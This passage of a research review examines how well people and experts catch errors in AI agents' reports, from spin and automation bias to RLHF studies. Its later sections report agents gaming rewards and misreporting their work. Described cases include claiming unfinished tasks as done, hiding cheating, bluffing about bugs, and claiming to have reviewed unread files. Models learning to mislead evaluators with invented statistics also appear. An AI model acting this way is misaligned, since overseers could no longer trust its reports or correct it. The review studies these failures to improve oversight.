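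For example, the new interface made people considerably more confident in their mistakes. People who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 4.82 out of 7 on average with the new interface and 3.64 with the ordinary one. The pooled standard deviation is 1.34, so the difference is 0.88 standard deviations. There were 11 such judgments with each interface, so *m* is 20 and the correction is 0.96, which gives a *g* of 0.85.

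The new interface also seemed to help participants find errors faster. When they correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 with the ordinary one (*g* = −0.65). But their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% with the new interface and 73% with the ordinary one (*g* = 0.18, calculated with a version of the formula for paired data).

Judging by the published averages, even this small gain came entirely from accepting more right answers, not from catching more errors. Participants accepted all 24 right answers with the new interface and 22 with the ordinary one. With each interface, they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers, a false acceptance rate of 46%.

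With the new interface, people's confidence also said less about whether the answer they accepted was right. With the ordinary display, their confidence averaged 5.05 when they accepted a right answer and 3.64 when they accepted a wrong one. With the new interface, the averages were 4.71 for right answers and 4.82 for wrong ones. Getting a second opinion whenever a reviewer felt unsure would have caught some of the mistakes made with the ordinary display, but would have been nearly useless with the new one.

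This may be partly because the interface put a green check mark next to every requirement the agent claimed to have met, even when the claim was false. Participants also tended to check things that had a clear answer, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. One said they could check certain facts but not whether the agent's search had been complete. A reviewer of an agent's closing message would face the same difficulty, because the message usually leaves out most of what the agent did.

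With only 12 participants, these estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved when finding errors runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the interface may not have saved any time. The interval for the effect on confidence in wrong acceptances runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which barely excludes zero. Many participants also redid the task themselves in the browser, which may have made accuracy more similar between the two interfaces, but research reviewers can rarely repeat a seven-hour experiment.

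*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) found much the same pattern in a separate experiment, where 14 people checked web agents' answers with and without a tool that reopens the pages the agent relied on. The tool made them faster and raised their average confidence from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. When the agent was wrong, they found the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with the tool and 17 of 28 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Some participants mainly checked that the agent had taken the expected actions and did not look closely at whether those actions were correct.

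### What researchers say and what they check

As with the students in the flight simulations, how much people say they trust a machine may not match how carefully they check it.

In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) asked 63 people to try CoSLR, a set of AI agents that helps researchers find papers and write literature reviews. The user has to approve the search strategy, the selection of papers and the final report. After about 15 minutes, participants rated how much they trusted the system's summaries and reports "without additional human checking". On a five-point scale, 22 (35%) chose one of the top two ratings, 22 chose the middle and 19 chose one of the bottom two. Participants who expected the system to save them more time tended to report more trust (rank correlation 0.30).

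Islam and colleagues warn that these ratings don't show that anyone would skip the checks. Some participants may have understood "additional" to mean checks beyond the approvals that CoSLR already requires. The researchers also did not measure how accurate the summaries were, so nobody can say whether the trust was excessive. They point out that a single click satisfies each approval. A record of approval therefore doesn't prove that a person examined the work.

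*How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (Gautam, Choi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to observing actual behavior. Fifteen researchers, most of them doctoral students, thought aloud while using AI tools to explore papers and develop research questions. Seven said the tools sound equally sure whether or not a question has a clear answer, which makes it hard to decide what needs the most scrutiny.

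Eight of the 15 participants checked AI output by hand, often rechecking the same names, dates and citations. All 15 also relied on signs of credibility, such as whether they knew a cited author's earlier work. These are reasonable defenses against invented references, but they would do little to expose a real number from the wrong run, and an agent reporting its own experiment may not cite anyone for the result.

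Gautam and colleagues did not plant errors, so we can't know from their study how many the researchers would have caught. People may also check more carefully when someone is recording them. In interviews cited by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 17 developers said they oversee agents through spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full review.

Distrust can also lead reviewers to ask for more explanation. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed software developers on how willing they would be to accept a code change without asking for further explanation if it had passed automated tests. They were less willing when an AI had written the change. For code restructuring, 146 respondents gave the AI's change a lower rating than a human's, and only 21 gave it a higher one. The survey measured stated attitudes, not decisions on real code. But if reviewers do ask for an explanation and the agent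 supplies it, they may read another persuasive text without inspecting the code any more closely.

People can get worse at finding errors while their ratings of trust stay the same. One part of *Critical or Compliant?* changed only the tone of the reasoning that readers saw. Confident wording lowered the log-odds of detecting an error by 0.49, which would reduce a 50% chance of noticing an error to 38%. The effect was strongest when the reasoning left something out. Readers' reported trust and their agreement with the conclusions stayed about the same.

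### The missing experiment

The tone experiment has roughly the right design for testing research narratives, but it used short chains of reasoning. A direct test would give expert reviewers the same results and files from an agent, vary or omit the narrative, and count the flaws they catch. Searches of arXiv, the main preprint server for AI research, found no such experiment, though one may exist elsewhere, such as in medical or psychology journals.

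The nearest equivalent is a small study in *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026). The team planted errors in a paper about an agent's work on predicting the effects of protein mutations. A language model suggested false statements that would misrepresent the code or logs. The team removed any that were obvious or almost impossible to find in the time available, leaving 36. They then gave eight machine learning researchers an hour each to review the paper.

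Four of the reviewers, chosen at random, had the paper and the code but could not use AI tools. Together they reported 21 problems, only one of which matched a planted error. The other four also had the agent's saved records and an AI assistant, called an audit agent, that could search this material and answer questions about it. They reported 33 problems, 14 of which matched planted errors. These reviewers found an average of 3.5 different planted errors each, so they still missed about 90% of all the planted errors.

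These results reflect poorly on unaided review, even when reviewers have the code. But Queen and colleagues varied the reviewers' tools and gave all eight the same paper, so the study can't separate the effect of persuasive writing from the difficulty of checking an unfamiliar codebase in an hour. The score also counted only planted errors, so reviewers got no credit for finding genuine flaws in the agent's original work.

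To test the effect of the narrative, the researchers would have to plant flaws in the experiments themselves, such as a faulty calculation or a missing run, and let the agent describe the work as if it were sound. Reviewers with and without the narrative could then look for the same flaws. Adding a group without the paper to this study would not be enough, because the errors were in the paper and that group would have had nothing to find.

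Another experiment by Queen and colleagues suggests that a reader can detect little from a report alone. They took 50 claims from each of three agents' reports, falsified half of them to inflate the results, and asked AI auditors to identify the false ones. For DiscoveryAgent, an auditor built on GPT-5.6 Sol achieved an F1 score of 0.965 with the agent's full records but only 0.268 with just the report. Marking all 50 claims as false would have scored 0.67, so the auditor must have missed most of the false ones. Human experts might do better by recognizing implausible results, but this experiment didn't test them.

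Other studies vary who or what wrote a text but don't measure whether readers catch its errors. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), participants read texts about artificial sweeteners, some of which had passed from one AI to another. They rated these versions about 0.5 to 1 point more credible on a seven-point scale, whether the original was cautious or assertive. The versions had a weaker effect on what participants intended to do. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), people edited abstracts that had been written by an AI or by humans. Reviewers accepted 77% of the AI-written abstracts and 74% of the human-written ones, which is not a significant difference.

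Other evidence suggests that presentation has limited power over reviewers. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) reports that developers responded differently to code changes depending on how agents described them, but still accepted some changes with poorly organized descriptions. The study was observational, so better descriptions may just have accompanied simpler or better code. In the case studies by Kirgis and colleagues, the two experts gave the agents' papers scores of 1 and 2 out of 6. One complained that it was "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important". An agent has to write reasonably well to mislead anyone, and the writing in these two papers apparently wasn't good enough.

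Participants in the Microsoft studies, the HANSEL experiment and the main DiscoveryAgent study could always see the agent's account. The third Microsoft study found a 46% false acceptance rate, but it had no comparison group that saw only the screenshots. People in such a group might have caught more of the wrong answers because no one had told them that the requirements were met, or fewer because they couldn't work out what the agent had been trying to do.

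## Whether expertise protects reviewers from persuasive write-ups

Most participants in the experiments on explanations were online workers or students, whereas the people who judge an agent's research are usually specialists, who should be harder to mislead. Even so, the machine learning researchers who reviewed DiscoveryAgent's paper missed most of its planted errors, even with an AI assistant. The study had no less qualified group for comparison, so it can't show how much their expertise helped.

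Expertise also has several parts, and a reviewer may have some without the others. A professor may know a subject thoroughly but be unable to follow the code, and a programmer who can follow the code may not notice that a result is implausible. Even reviewers with decades of experience or a certificate in critical reading may not be good at following code or spotting implausible results.

### Spin in cancer-trial abstracts

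The most direct test of how wording affects expert readers predates AI-written research. Medical researchers call reporting *spin* when it makes a treatment look more beneficial than the results show. For a randomized trial published in 2014, Isabelle Boutron and colleagues chose published abstracts of cancer trials whose main outcome was not statistically significant but whose conclusions contained spin. They then rewrote each abstract to remove the spin, keeping the reported results the same.

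The 300 participants were clinicians who knew how trials work, having published them, run them or reviewed grant applications for French national funders. Half read an abstract with spin and half read one without. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* reports their answers to the main question, whether the treatment would benefit patients, on a scale from 0 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely). The average answer was 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without, a difference of 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35).

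This shift is modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the ratings followed bell curves, a random reader of the spun version would give a higher rating than a random reader of the plain version about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if spin had no effect. Both averages are below the middle of the scale, so the typical reader remained doubtful about the treatment.

Clinicians who read the spun version also rated the trial as less rigorous (4.5 against 5.1) and were more interested in reading the full article (5.1 against 4.3). Spin seems to have aroused some suspicion and still affected the perceived benefit, although the two effects may have occurred in different readers. Wanting to read the full article is a good response to a suspicious abstract, but the clinicians only had to say they were interested, not read it. A reviewer with dozens of agents' reports to read may be just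 as interested in the files behind them and still never open them.

Spin had a larger effect on people without medical training in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of spin*, where patients and caregivers read health news stories and answered nearly the same question. Spin raised their average rating by 1.7 points for stories about preclinical studies and 1.8 points for stories about early trials in people, about 0.7 standard deviations in each case. Spin may have affected the clinicians less because of their expertise, or because they read abstracts, which can't exaggerate as freely as news stories. No trial gave the same text to both kinds of reader.

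### When the abstract states the main result

A later trial was more reassuring. In early 2017, Shinohara, Aoki and colleagues randomly assigned 622 Japanese primary care physicians to read an abstract with or without an overstated conclusion (*Influence of overstated abstract conclusions on clinicians*). The researchers added any missing information about the main outcome, so a careful reader could see that the overstated conclusion went beyond the results. Boutron's spun abstracts sometimes left out the main outcome or reported it incompletely, which made this comparison harder or impossible.

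*Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* (Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues, 2019) concludes that physicians judge an abstract soundly, with or without an overstatement, when it reports the main outcome clearly. This fits the maze experiments, in which explanations helped once people could easily check them. But "soundly" is generous, because 127 of the 286 physicians who read an overstated conclusion (44%) rated its validity at five or more on a scale from 0 to 10.

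Tsujimoto and colleagues wanted to know which physicians did better. Those who had led a clinical study were much more likely to give an overstated conclusion a low rating, with about three times the odds of other physicians after adjustment for other characteristics. But they were also more likely to give a low rating to a conclusion that was not overstated. If a rating of five or more counts as accepting the conclusion, the published counts give these results:

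| | Sound conclusions accepted, *H* | Overstated conclusions accepted, *F* | Discrimination, *d′* | Acceptance threshold, *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had led a clinical study | 50% | 33% | 0.44 | +0.22 |
| Had not | 60% | 51% | 0.22 | −0.14 |

(For physicians who had not led a study, the paper gives 63% in place of the 60% that its counts imply. Using 63% would raise *d′* to 0.30.)

Physicians with research experience were clearly stricter, since the difference in the threshold is more than three times its standard error. But the data don't establish that they were better at telling overstated conclusions from sound ones, because the difference in discrimination is no larger than its standard error. Strictness would still be useful to a reviewer whose main worry is accepting something false.

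Physicians were less likely to spot an overstatement the longer ago they had graduated. Each additional decade multiplied the odds by 0.67, which would turn a 50% chance into 40%. Ratings of sound conclusions did not vary with time since graduation, so senior physicians seem to have been worse at telling overstated conclusions from sound ones. Tsujimoto and colleagues suggest that this is because many of them graduated before Japanese medical schools made training in the critical use of evidence compulsory. Yet physicians who had attended a workshop on the subject did no better than those who had not (odds ratio 0.93, 95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.60).

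These are associations among volunteers, most of whom spent less than four minutes on the task. Peer reviewers have a whole paper and usually take much longer.

### Errors inserted into full papers

In the best-known test of peer review, expert reviewers had more time and more text but still missed most of the major errors. Researchers added nine major and five minor errors to each of three papers reporting randomized trials, then sent the papers to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, and each reviewer found an average of about 2.6 to 3 of the nine major errors.

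Reviewers differed widely in how many errors they found. For the paper in which they found an average of 2.58 of the 9 errors, the standard deviation was 1.9. If every reviewer had the same 29% chance of finding each error, the standard deviation would be only √(9 × 0.29 × 0.71), or about 1.4. Some reviewers must have been more thorough than others, or perhaps some stopped looking once they had found an error bad enough to reject the paper. Reviewers who stopped early would have low scores but would still have protected the journal from publishing a flawed paper.

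The experiment shows that qualified people overlook serious flaws in ordinary scientific papers. Nobody reviewed the same trials without the write-up, so the experiment can't establish whether persuasive writing was the cause.

Training reviewers has not helped much. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four randomized trials with 616 reviewers. Some received workshops, self-study packages, mentoring or feedback from editors, while the others followed their journal's usual procedure. The training had no detectable effect on the quality of reviews, though this finding is uncertain because results differed between trials and the confidence interval was wide. In the one trial that measured time, trained reviewers spent an average of 117 minutes on a paper and untrained reviewers spent 109, so the training did not make them noticeably slower or more careful.

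More specific help worked better in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*. Junior researchers learned to use an online tool based on a standard checklist for reporting trials, and they detected inadequate reporting in 119 papers more accurately than the journals' usual review process did. The study combined training with a tool, so it's unclear which made the difference. Inadequate reporting is also easier to define than a wrong conclusion. Still, the junior reviewers did well when they had exact criteria, despite having less experience than the people journals normally ask.

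### Doctors with a mistaken AI

Unlike these papers, an agent's report is written by a machine, which in effect recommends its own conclusions. Medicine provides the clearest evidence on how experts respond to a machine's wrong recommendations.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms for how suspicious they looked. The radiologists saw suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. They made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

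| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists resisted it more than twice as often as the beginners, but they still gave the wrong grade more than half of the time. All three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases could not have predicted who would resist a wrong one. It may be just as hard to predict which reviewers of agents' reports would resist a bad report, if most of the reports they have handled were sound.

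*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial from 2025, studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

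Independent graders who did not know which group each physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with the original recommendations and 73.3% with the altered ones; after statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the original recommendations and 76.1% with the altered ones. Only half of the second group's cases included bad advice. If these physicians matched the first group on the other half, they were right on only about 62% of the cases with bad advice.

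The physicians had learned to evaluate a model's output and were free to ignore it, so the training did not make them immune. The trial can't show whether the training helped at all, because every participant had received it. The trial also had no group without AI, so some of the difference may come from the first group getting good advice. For the same reason, the trial can't show how many physicians abandoned a correct diagnosis they would have made alone.

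*Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a study that gives another reason not to rely on knowledge of AI for protection. In the study, people with higher AI literacy who used ChatGPT to answer law school admission questions were more confident about their performance but judged it less accurately.

### Experts who give AI too little weight

Some experts instead trust AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve the average performance of professional radiologists, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight.

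Evidence that experts underuse AI doesn't contradict evidence that they adopt some of its errors, because they can do both. Suppose an AI is right about 90% of scans and a radiologist about 80%, each scan has two possible diagnoses, and the AI and radiologist make errors independently. They will disagree on 26% of scans, and the AI will be right in 69% of these disagreements. If both kinds of misdiagnosis are equally serious, the radiologist should always side with the AI. A radiologist who does so only half the time gives the AI too little weight, but still adopts half of the wrong answers they would have avoided by working alone.

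Agarwal and colleagues also found that the radiologists treated the AI's prediction and their own information as statistically independent, which leads to counting the same evidence twice. If a shadow on a scan makes the radiologist suspect pneumonia, and the AI predicts pneumonia because of the same shadow, the AI's agreement adds less evidence than it seems to. Similarly, a reviewer may find a graph convincing, then become more certain after reading that the agent drew the same conclusion from it.

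Specialists may also gain less from AI. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. A clear report might likewise be most useful to the reviewers who are least able to notice its mistakes.

### A machine's approval and a machine's severity

The radiologists and physicians received advice about the case itself. A research report also contains judgments of the work, as when the kernel agent wrote that all its checks had passed. *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested how such judgments affect *abstract screening*, in which people decide which studies belong in a literature review. The 977 participants were Western graduate students, Asian holders of bachelor's degrees and Western professionals. The researchers randomly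 assigned them to see an AI comment that recommended including an abstract, one that disapproved of it, or no AI comment. They also varied whether the abstract was attributed to a prestigious journal, a less prestigious one or none.

The AI's verdict strongly biased decisions in all three groups. The journal's name had little influence, except that people wrongly included more irrelevant abstracts when the journal was prestigious. Graduate education and professional experience did not stop people from deferring to the AI, although a professional is not necessarily an expert on the subject of a given abstract. The result also suggests that readers who have learned to discount a journal's prestige may still defer to an AI.

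Whether reviewers defer more to an AI's verdict than to a colleague's seems to depend on the verdict. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a grade of 5 out of 10 on a student's exercise. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI had. The grade was always wrong. In the harsh version, the student had four of five answers right and deserved an 8. In the lenient version, the student had one right and deserved a 2. A list next to the exercise marked each answer as correct or incorrect, so teachers could work out the proper grade by counting.

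When a grade was too harsh, teachers corrected less of the error if it was labelled as an AI's rather than a human's. Their own grades differed from the fair one by an average of 1.59 points with the AI label and 1.39 with the human label. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the grade was too lenient, the label had no statistically significant effect, though the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval −0.63 to 0.41).

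The lenient version is evidence that teachers don't defer to machines in general. When asked, they were also wary of AI graders and, on average, somewhat unwilling to let an AI grade. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou offers an explanation for the difference between the versions: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The study's data on this are hard to interpret, because Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the AI label's effect on harsh grades to teachers seeing the AI as more able, but also report that teachers rated AI graders as less able than human ones in both versions. The teachers gave these ratings after choosing their grades, so they may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

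If strictness makes a machine seem competent, an agent that criticizes its own work could gain trust for the rest of its report. Nobody has tested this, but agents already add many caveats to their papers in response to AI reviewers.

The label was also a smaller problem than the teachers' tendency to correct the original grade only partway. That grade was off by 3 points. Even when it was labelled as a human's and the answers were already marked, the teachers' own grades were nearly 1.4 points from the fair grade in the harsh version and 1.9 in the lenient one. Some may have been deliberately giving partial credit, but many appear to have started from the grade in front of them and adjusted it too little, whoever they thought had given it. If so, hiding that an AI wrote a report would do little to help its reviewers.

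The AI label had its clearest effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. The estimates for these groups overlap with those for other teachers, so the differences are tentative. Still, they don't support the idea that being comfortable with technology makes someone better at checking it.

### Skeptics catch more errors and reject more good work

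Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias in the Loop* that reviewers' performance was more strongly associated with their attitudes toward AI than with their age, sex or ethnicity. In their experiment, the researchers asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. A week earlier, 1,230 of them had answered a survey about AI and automation.

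Skeptical participants accepted fewer wrong figures than enthusiasts did and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures. Their higher accuracy is not enough to show that they had better judgment. Beck and colleagues scored each person on seven tables, four of which contained an error, and that mix favors people who reject more figures. Suppose a skeptic rejects five percentage points more of both the wrong and the right figures than an enthusiast does. The skeptic's accuracy is then higher by 5 × 4/7 − 5 × 3/7, or 0.7 points. If only one figure in ten were wrong, it would be four points lower.

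The researchers measured attitudes instead of assigning them, so making someone more skeptical might not have the same effect as skepticism they already have. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people who followed an AI's biased advice more often were also more likely to trust AI in health care (correlation 0.35), but following the advice could have increased their trust.

### Knowing the subject and being able to check

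Participants in Beck's experiment did worst when judging a figure required knowledge of emissions accounting. They corrected 82% of the figures with a typing error, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those where the AI had taken a real value from the wrong year or category. They corrected only 31% when they had to understand the rules for classifying emissions. In one table the AI's figure was correct, but recognizing this required knowing two different ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. Lack of knowledge led people to accept wrong figures and to reject a right one, so being more or less trusting would not have fixed both problems.

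A value taken from the wrong year or category is much like a misattributed number in an agent's report. Participants caught most of these wrong values because the right one was in a table on the same screen. With an agent's report, the right value may be in one of hundreds of result files. Reviewers who can't search those files and follow the code won't have the advantage participants had, however well they know the field.

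On present evidence, a reviewer of an agent's report should know the specific topic and be able to trace claims through the files. The radiology results support choosing for topic knowledge, since experience with mammograms gave real but incomplete protection. Seniority, a general workshop on critical reading and familiarity with AI are much weaker reasons to choose someone. A skeptical reviewer can accept fewer false results, but will probably also reject more sound ones.

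When agents work across many fields, it may be difficult to find people who know the specific topic. Gusev and Bernal Neira write that they may lack the ability, as well as the time, to decide whether to trust some of their agents' results.

Even an expert in the report's subject may notice a false statement more easily than a slanted choice of question. Requarth argues that rejecting a bad suggestion is a different skill from noticing that an AI has changed what one is thinking about. Experts can be poor at noticing such changes. In one experiment Requarth describes, researchers gave real estate agents and students listings with manipulated prices. The prices influenced both groups' valuations equally, but the students admitted this and the agents largely denied it. An expert reviewer could likewise be swayed, without noticing, by the kernel agent's description of a missed goal as "itself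 a finding". Requarth knows of no study that has followed scientists using AI in their own field to see whether their thinking shifts without their noticing.

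## Whether training on approval makes wrong results more convincing

Errors that reviewers tend to miss may affect how agents write as well as what reviewers accept. Many developers train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model called a *reward model* learns to predict their ratings, and the developers adjust the first model to produce outputs with higher predicted ratings. If raters overlook an error in a report, training rewards the report as if it were sound.

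### How approval favors errors that reviewers miss

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 reports. A hundred contain an arithmetic slip, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and another hundred compare a new method with an unfairly weak rival, which reviewers catch 20% of the time. A report gets a low reward if reviewers catch an error and a high reward otherwise. In the simplest case, training removes the same share of each kind of error that reviewers catch, which is 90% of the arithmetic slips and 20% of the unfair comparisons.

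| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slips | 100 | 10 |
| Unfair comparisons | 100 | 80 |
| Total errors | 200 | 90 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 110 | 25 |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 90 | 65 |
| False acceptance rate | 45% | 72% |

Unfair comparisons rise from 50% of all errors to 89%. The false acceptance rate rises from 45% to 72%, although the reviewers are as careful as before. They will also overestimate the agent's progress, because the number of errors they catch falls by 77% while the total falls by only 55%.

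The agent has still improved, since reviewers now accept 65 flawed reports instead of 90. Removing the errors that reviewers catch makes the average remaining error harder to spot, but it doesn't make reviewers accept more errors. They would do that only if training also created new errors that they tend to miss. An agent might learn, for example, to replace a table that reveals its mistakes with a vague claim in prose. If at least 32 of the 90 suppressed slips turned into errors as hard to catch as the unfair comparisons, reviewers would accept more flawed reports than before, even though the agent made fewer errors overall.

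Bowkis and colleagues' warning about training on human approval therefore covers a mild possibility and a serious one. To tell them apart, people have to judge a model's work from before and after this training.

### A test with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran the first systematic test of this kind. One small language model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its choices. Another wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. For the reading task, 35 people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests.

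The researchers trained the reading model once with a task-specific reward model, which imitated people's judgments of similar arguments, and once with a general one based on users' preferences between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only a few simple tests.

| | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False acceptance rate, before and after |
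|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After the models were trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance, although the models were right about as often as before. Wen and colleagues calculated the false acceptance rate only on questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain why the rate rose. Errors became harder to catch without becoming rarer, which is worse than the outcome in the table of 1,000 reports.

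The reading model learned to support wrong answers with invented statistics and selective quotations. It also argued more consistently, whereas the earlier version sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58% for the earlier version's program. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they were not being lazy.

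The researchers also trained models by rewarding correct answers. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The harm therefore seems to come from rewarding approval rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### Objections to the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reward models in the reading task never received the passage. They therefore couldn't distinguish real quotations from invented ones, and could mostly reward only how plausible an argument sounded. The model in training received only the beginning of the passage, which, according to GPT-4o, lacked the information needed to answer the question in nearly nine cases out of ten. Without that information, the model couldn't find the right answer and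 could earn more reward only by arguing better.

Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward, using a newer model that was given the full passages and reasoned before answering. Training raised this model's accuracy from 49% to 72%, while the original model's had stayed at about 50%.

They attribute the original problem entirely to the missing text, but their results don't support so strong a conclusion. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The newer model or the new prompt must also have made a difference.

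They also did not repeat the human study. At 72% accuracy, 28% of the answers are still wrong, and nobody measured how convincing those answers were. Errors can become harder to catch while becoming rarer, so higher accuracy alone doesn't show that people would be less likely to believe the errors that remain.

These objections apply less to the programming result. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short during training, but Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if this and similar limitations explained most of the effect. They also accept that optimizing for human feedback can create incentives to mislead.

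Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. They argue that many training systems shorten text, and say they withheld the passage deliberately to imitate people who have no time to check long sources. Their paper doesn't mention this choice, which makes "standard" a poor description of the setup. But a reviewer who approves an agent's report without opening its files lacks the source material, much as the reward model lacked the passage. The reading experiment is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, but better evidence about what could happen if developers trained research agents on the approval of such reviewers.

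### Agents that oversell their work

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research published *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an account of working with much more capable agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The agents often left difficult tasks unfinished and reported success, or mentioned problems only where a reader would easily overlook them. One agent used a script to set up new computers and reported that the job was done, even though the script had printed errors. Another merged several solutions to a problem without pointing out that one of them got its high score by cheating, though it said so immediately when Greenblatt asked.

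Greenblatt also had AI reviewers check the agents' work. The reviewers helped, but the agents' write-ups sometimes convinced them that an agent had achieved something it hadn't. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer was told to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. Runs in which the agent cheated could look better to a reviewer than honest runs that achieved more.

This is one researcher's experience with unusually hard tasks, many of which agents worked on for long periods without supervision. Greenblatt says ordinary software work probably produces fewer of these problems, and that it is often unclear whether an agent was misleading or incompetent. He doesn't think the agents were deliberately sabotaging anything.

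He suspects the main cause is poor rewards on tasks that are hard to check. If a grader can't easily tell whether an agent has completed a difficult step, an agent that tries the step and visibly fails may score worse than one that skips it and doesn't say so. Over many rounds of training, the agent learns to look successful.

*EnvOpt* (2026) describes a reward of this kind. Two agents tried to deliver audio clips before they had permission, and the system rejected both attempts. One agent apologized, while the other claimed to have delivered the clips. Both later obtained permission and completed the delivery. Both received the full reward because the grading program checked only the final delivery, not what the agents had said.

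Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when a reward will teach a model to bluff. In one of their tasks, a model has to say whether a program contains a bug. It can answer "correct" without proof and always receive a payment *b*. Or it can answer "buggy" and supply an input on which the program fails, which earns a payment *r* only if a test confirms the failure. Suppose the program does contain a bug, and the model finds a valid input with probability *p*. An honest attempt earns *pr* on average and a bluff earns *b*, so honesty should survive when

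*pr* / *b* > 1

A model that succeeds 70% of the time needs a reward for honest work at least 1.43 times as large as the reward for bluffing, or bluffing will bring more reward on average. Experiments with small models largely fit this rule. No model ended up mostly bluffing when honest work had the higher average reward, but models usually did when its average reward was much lower. Some models stayed honest when it was only slightly lower, because practice made their attempts succeed more often. In one set of tasks, the researchers could still read the truth from the internal activity of a model that had learned to bluff.

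Increasing the reward for finding bugs doesn't fully solve the problem. At a reward ratio of 3, two models labeled about half of the correct programs as buggy. A research agent with a similar reward might report flaws that don't exist.

Training that rewards only correct answers can make a model more or less likely to admit its failures. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles 20 times, rewarding only correct solutions. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. The average was 63%, compared with 68% before training, and half of the models admitted more failures than before. Even with the same data and objective, changing how the computer grouped its calculations could produce very different admission rates. Reviewers therefore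 can't assume that a new version of an agent with a similar benchmark score admits its failures as often as the last one.

### A forecast and the evidence since

Greenblatt expected many of these problems to shrink. He gave about a 70% chance that within a year they would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using agents, and about a 45% chance that they would virtually disappear. These forecasts apply to tasks as hard for future agents as his were for Opus 4.6. He thought similar behavior would very likely persist on tasks that are very hard to check, such as ones where human experts often disagree.

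The year runs until April 2027, but overselling was still common in September 2026. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files small enough to read in full. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 80% of those runs, it claimed to have reviewed everything or didn't mention the unread files.

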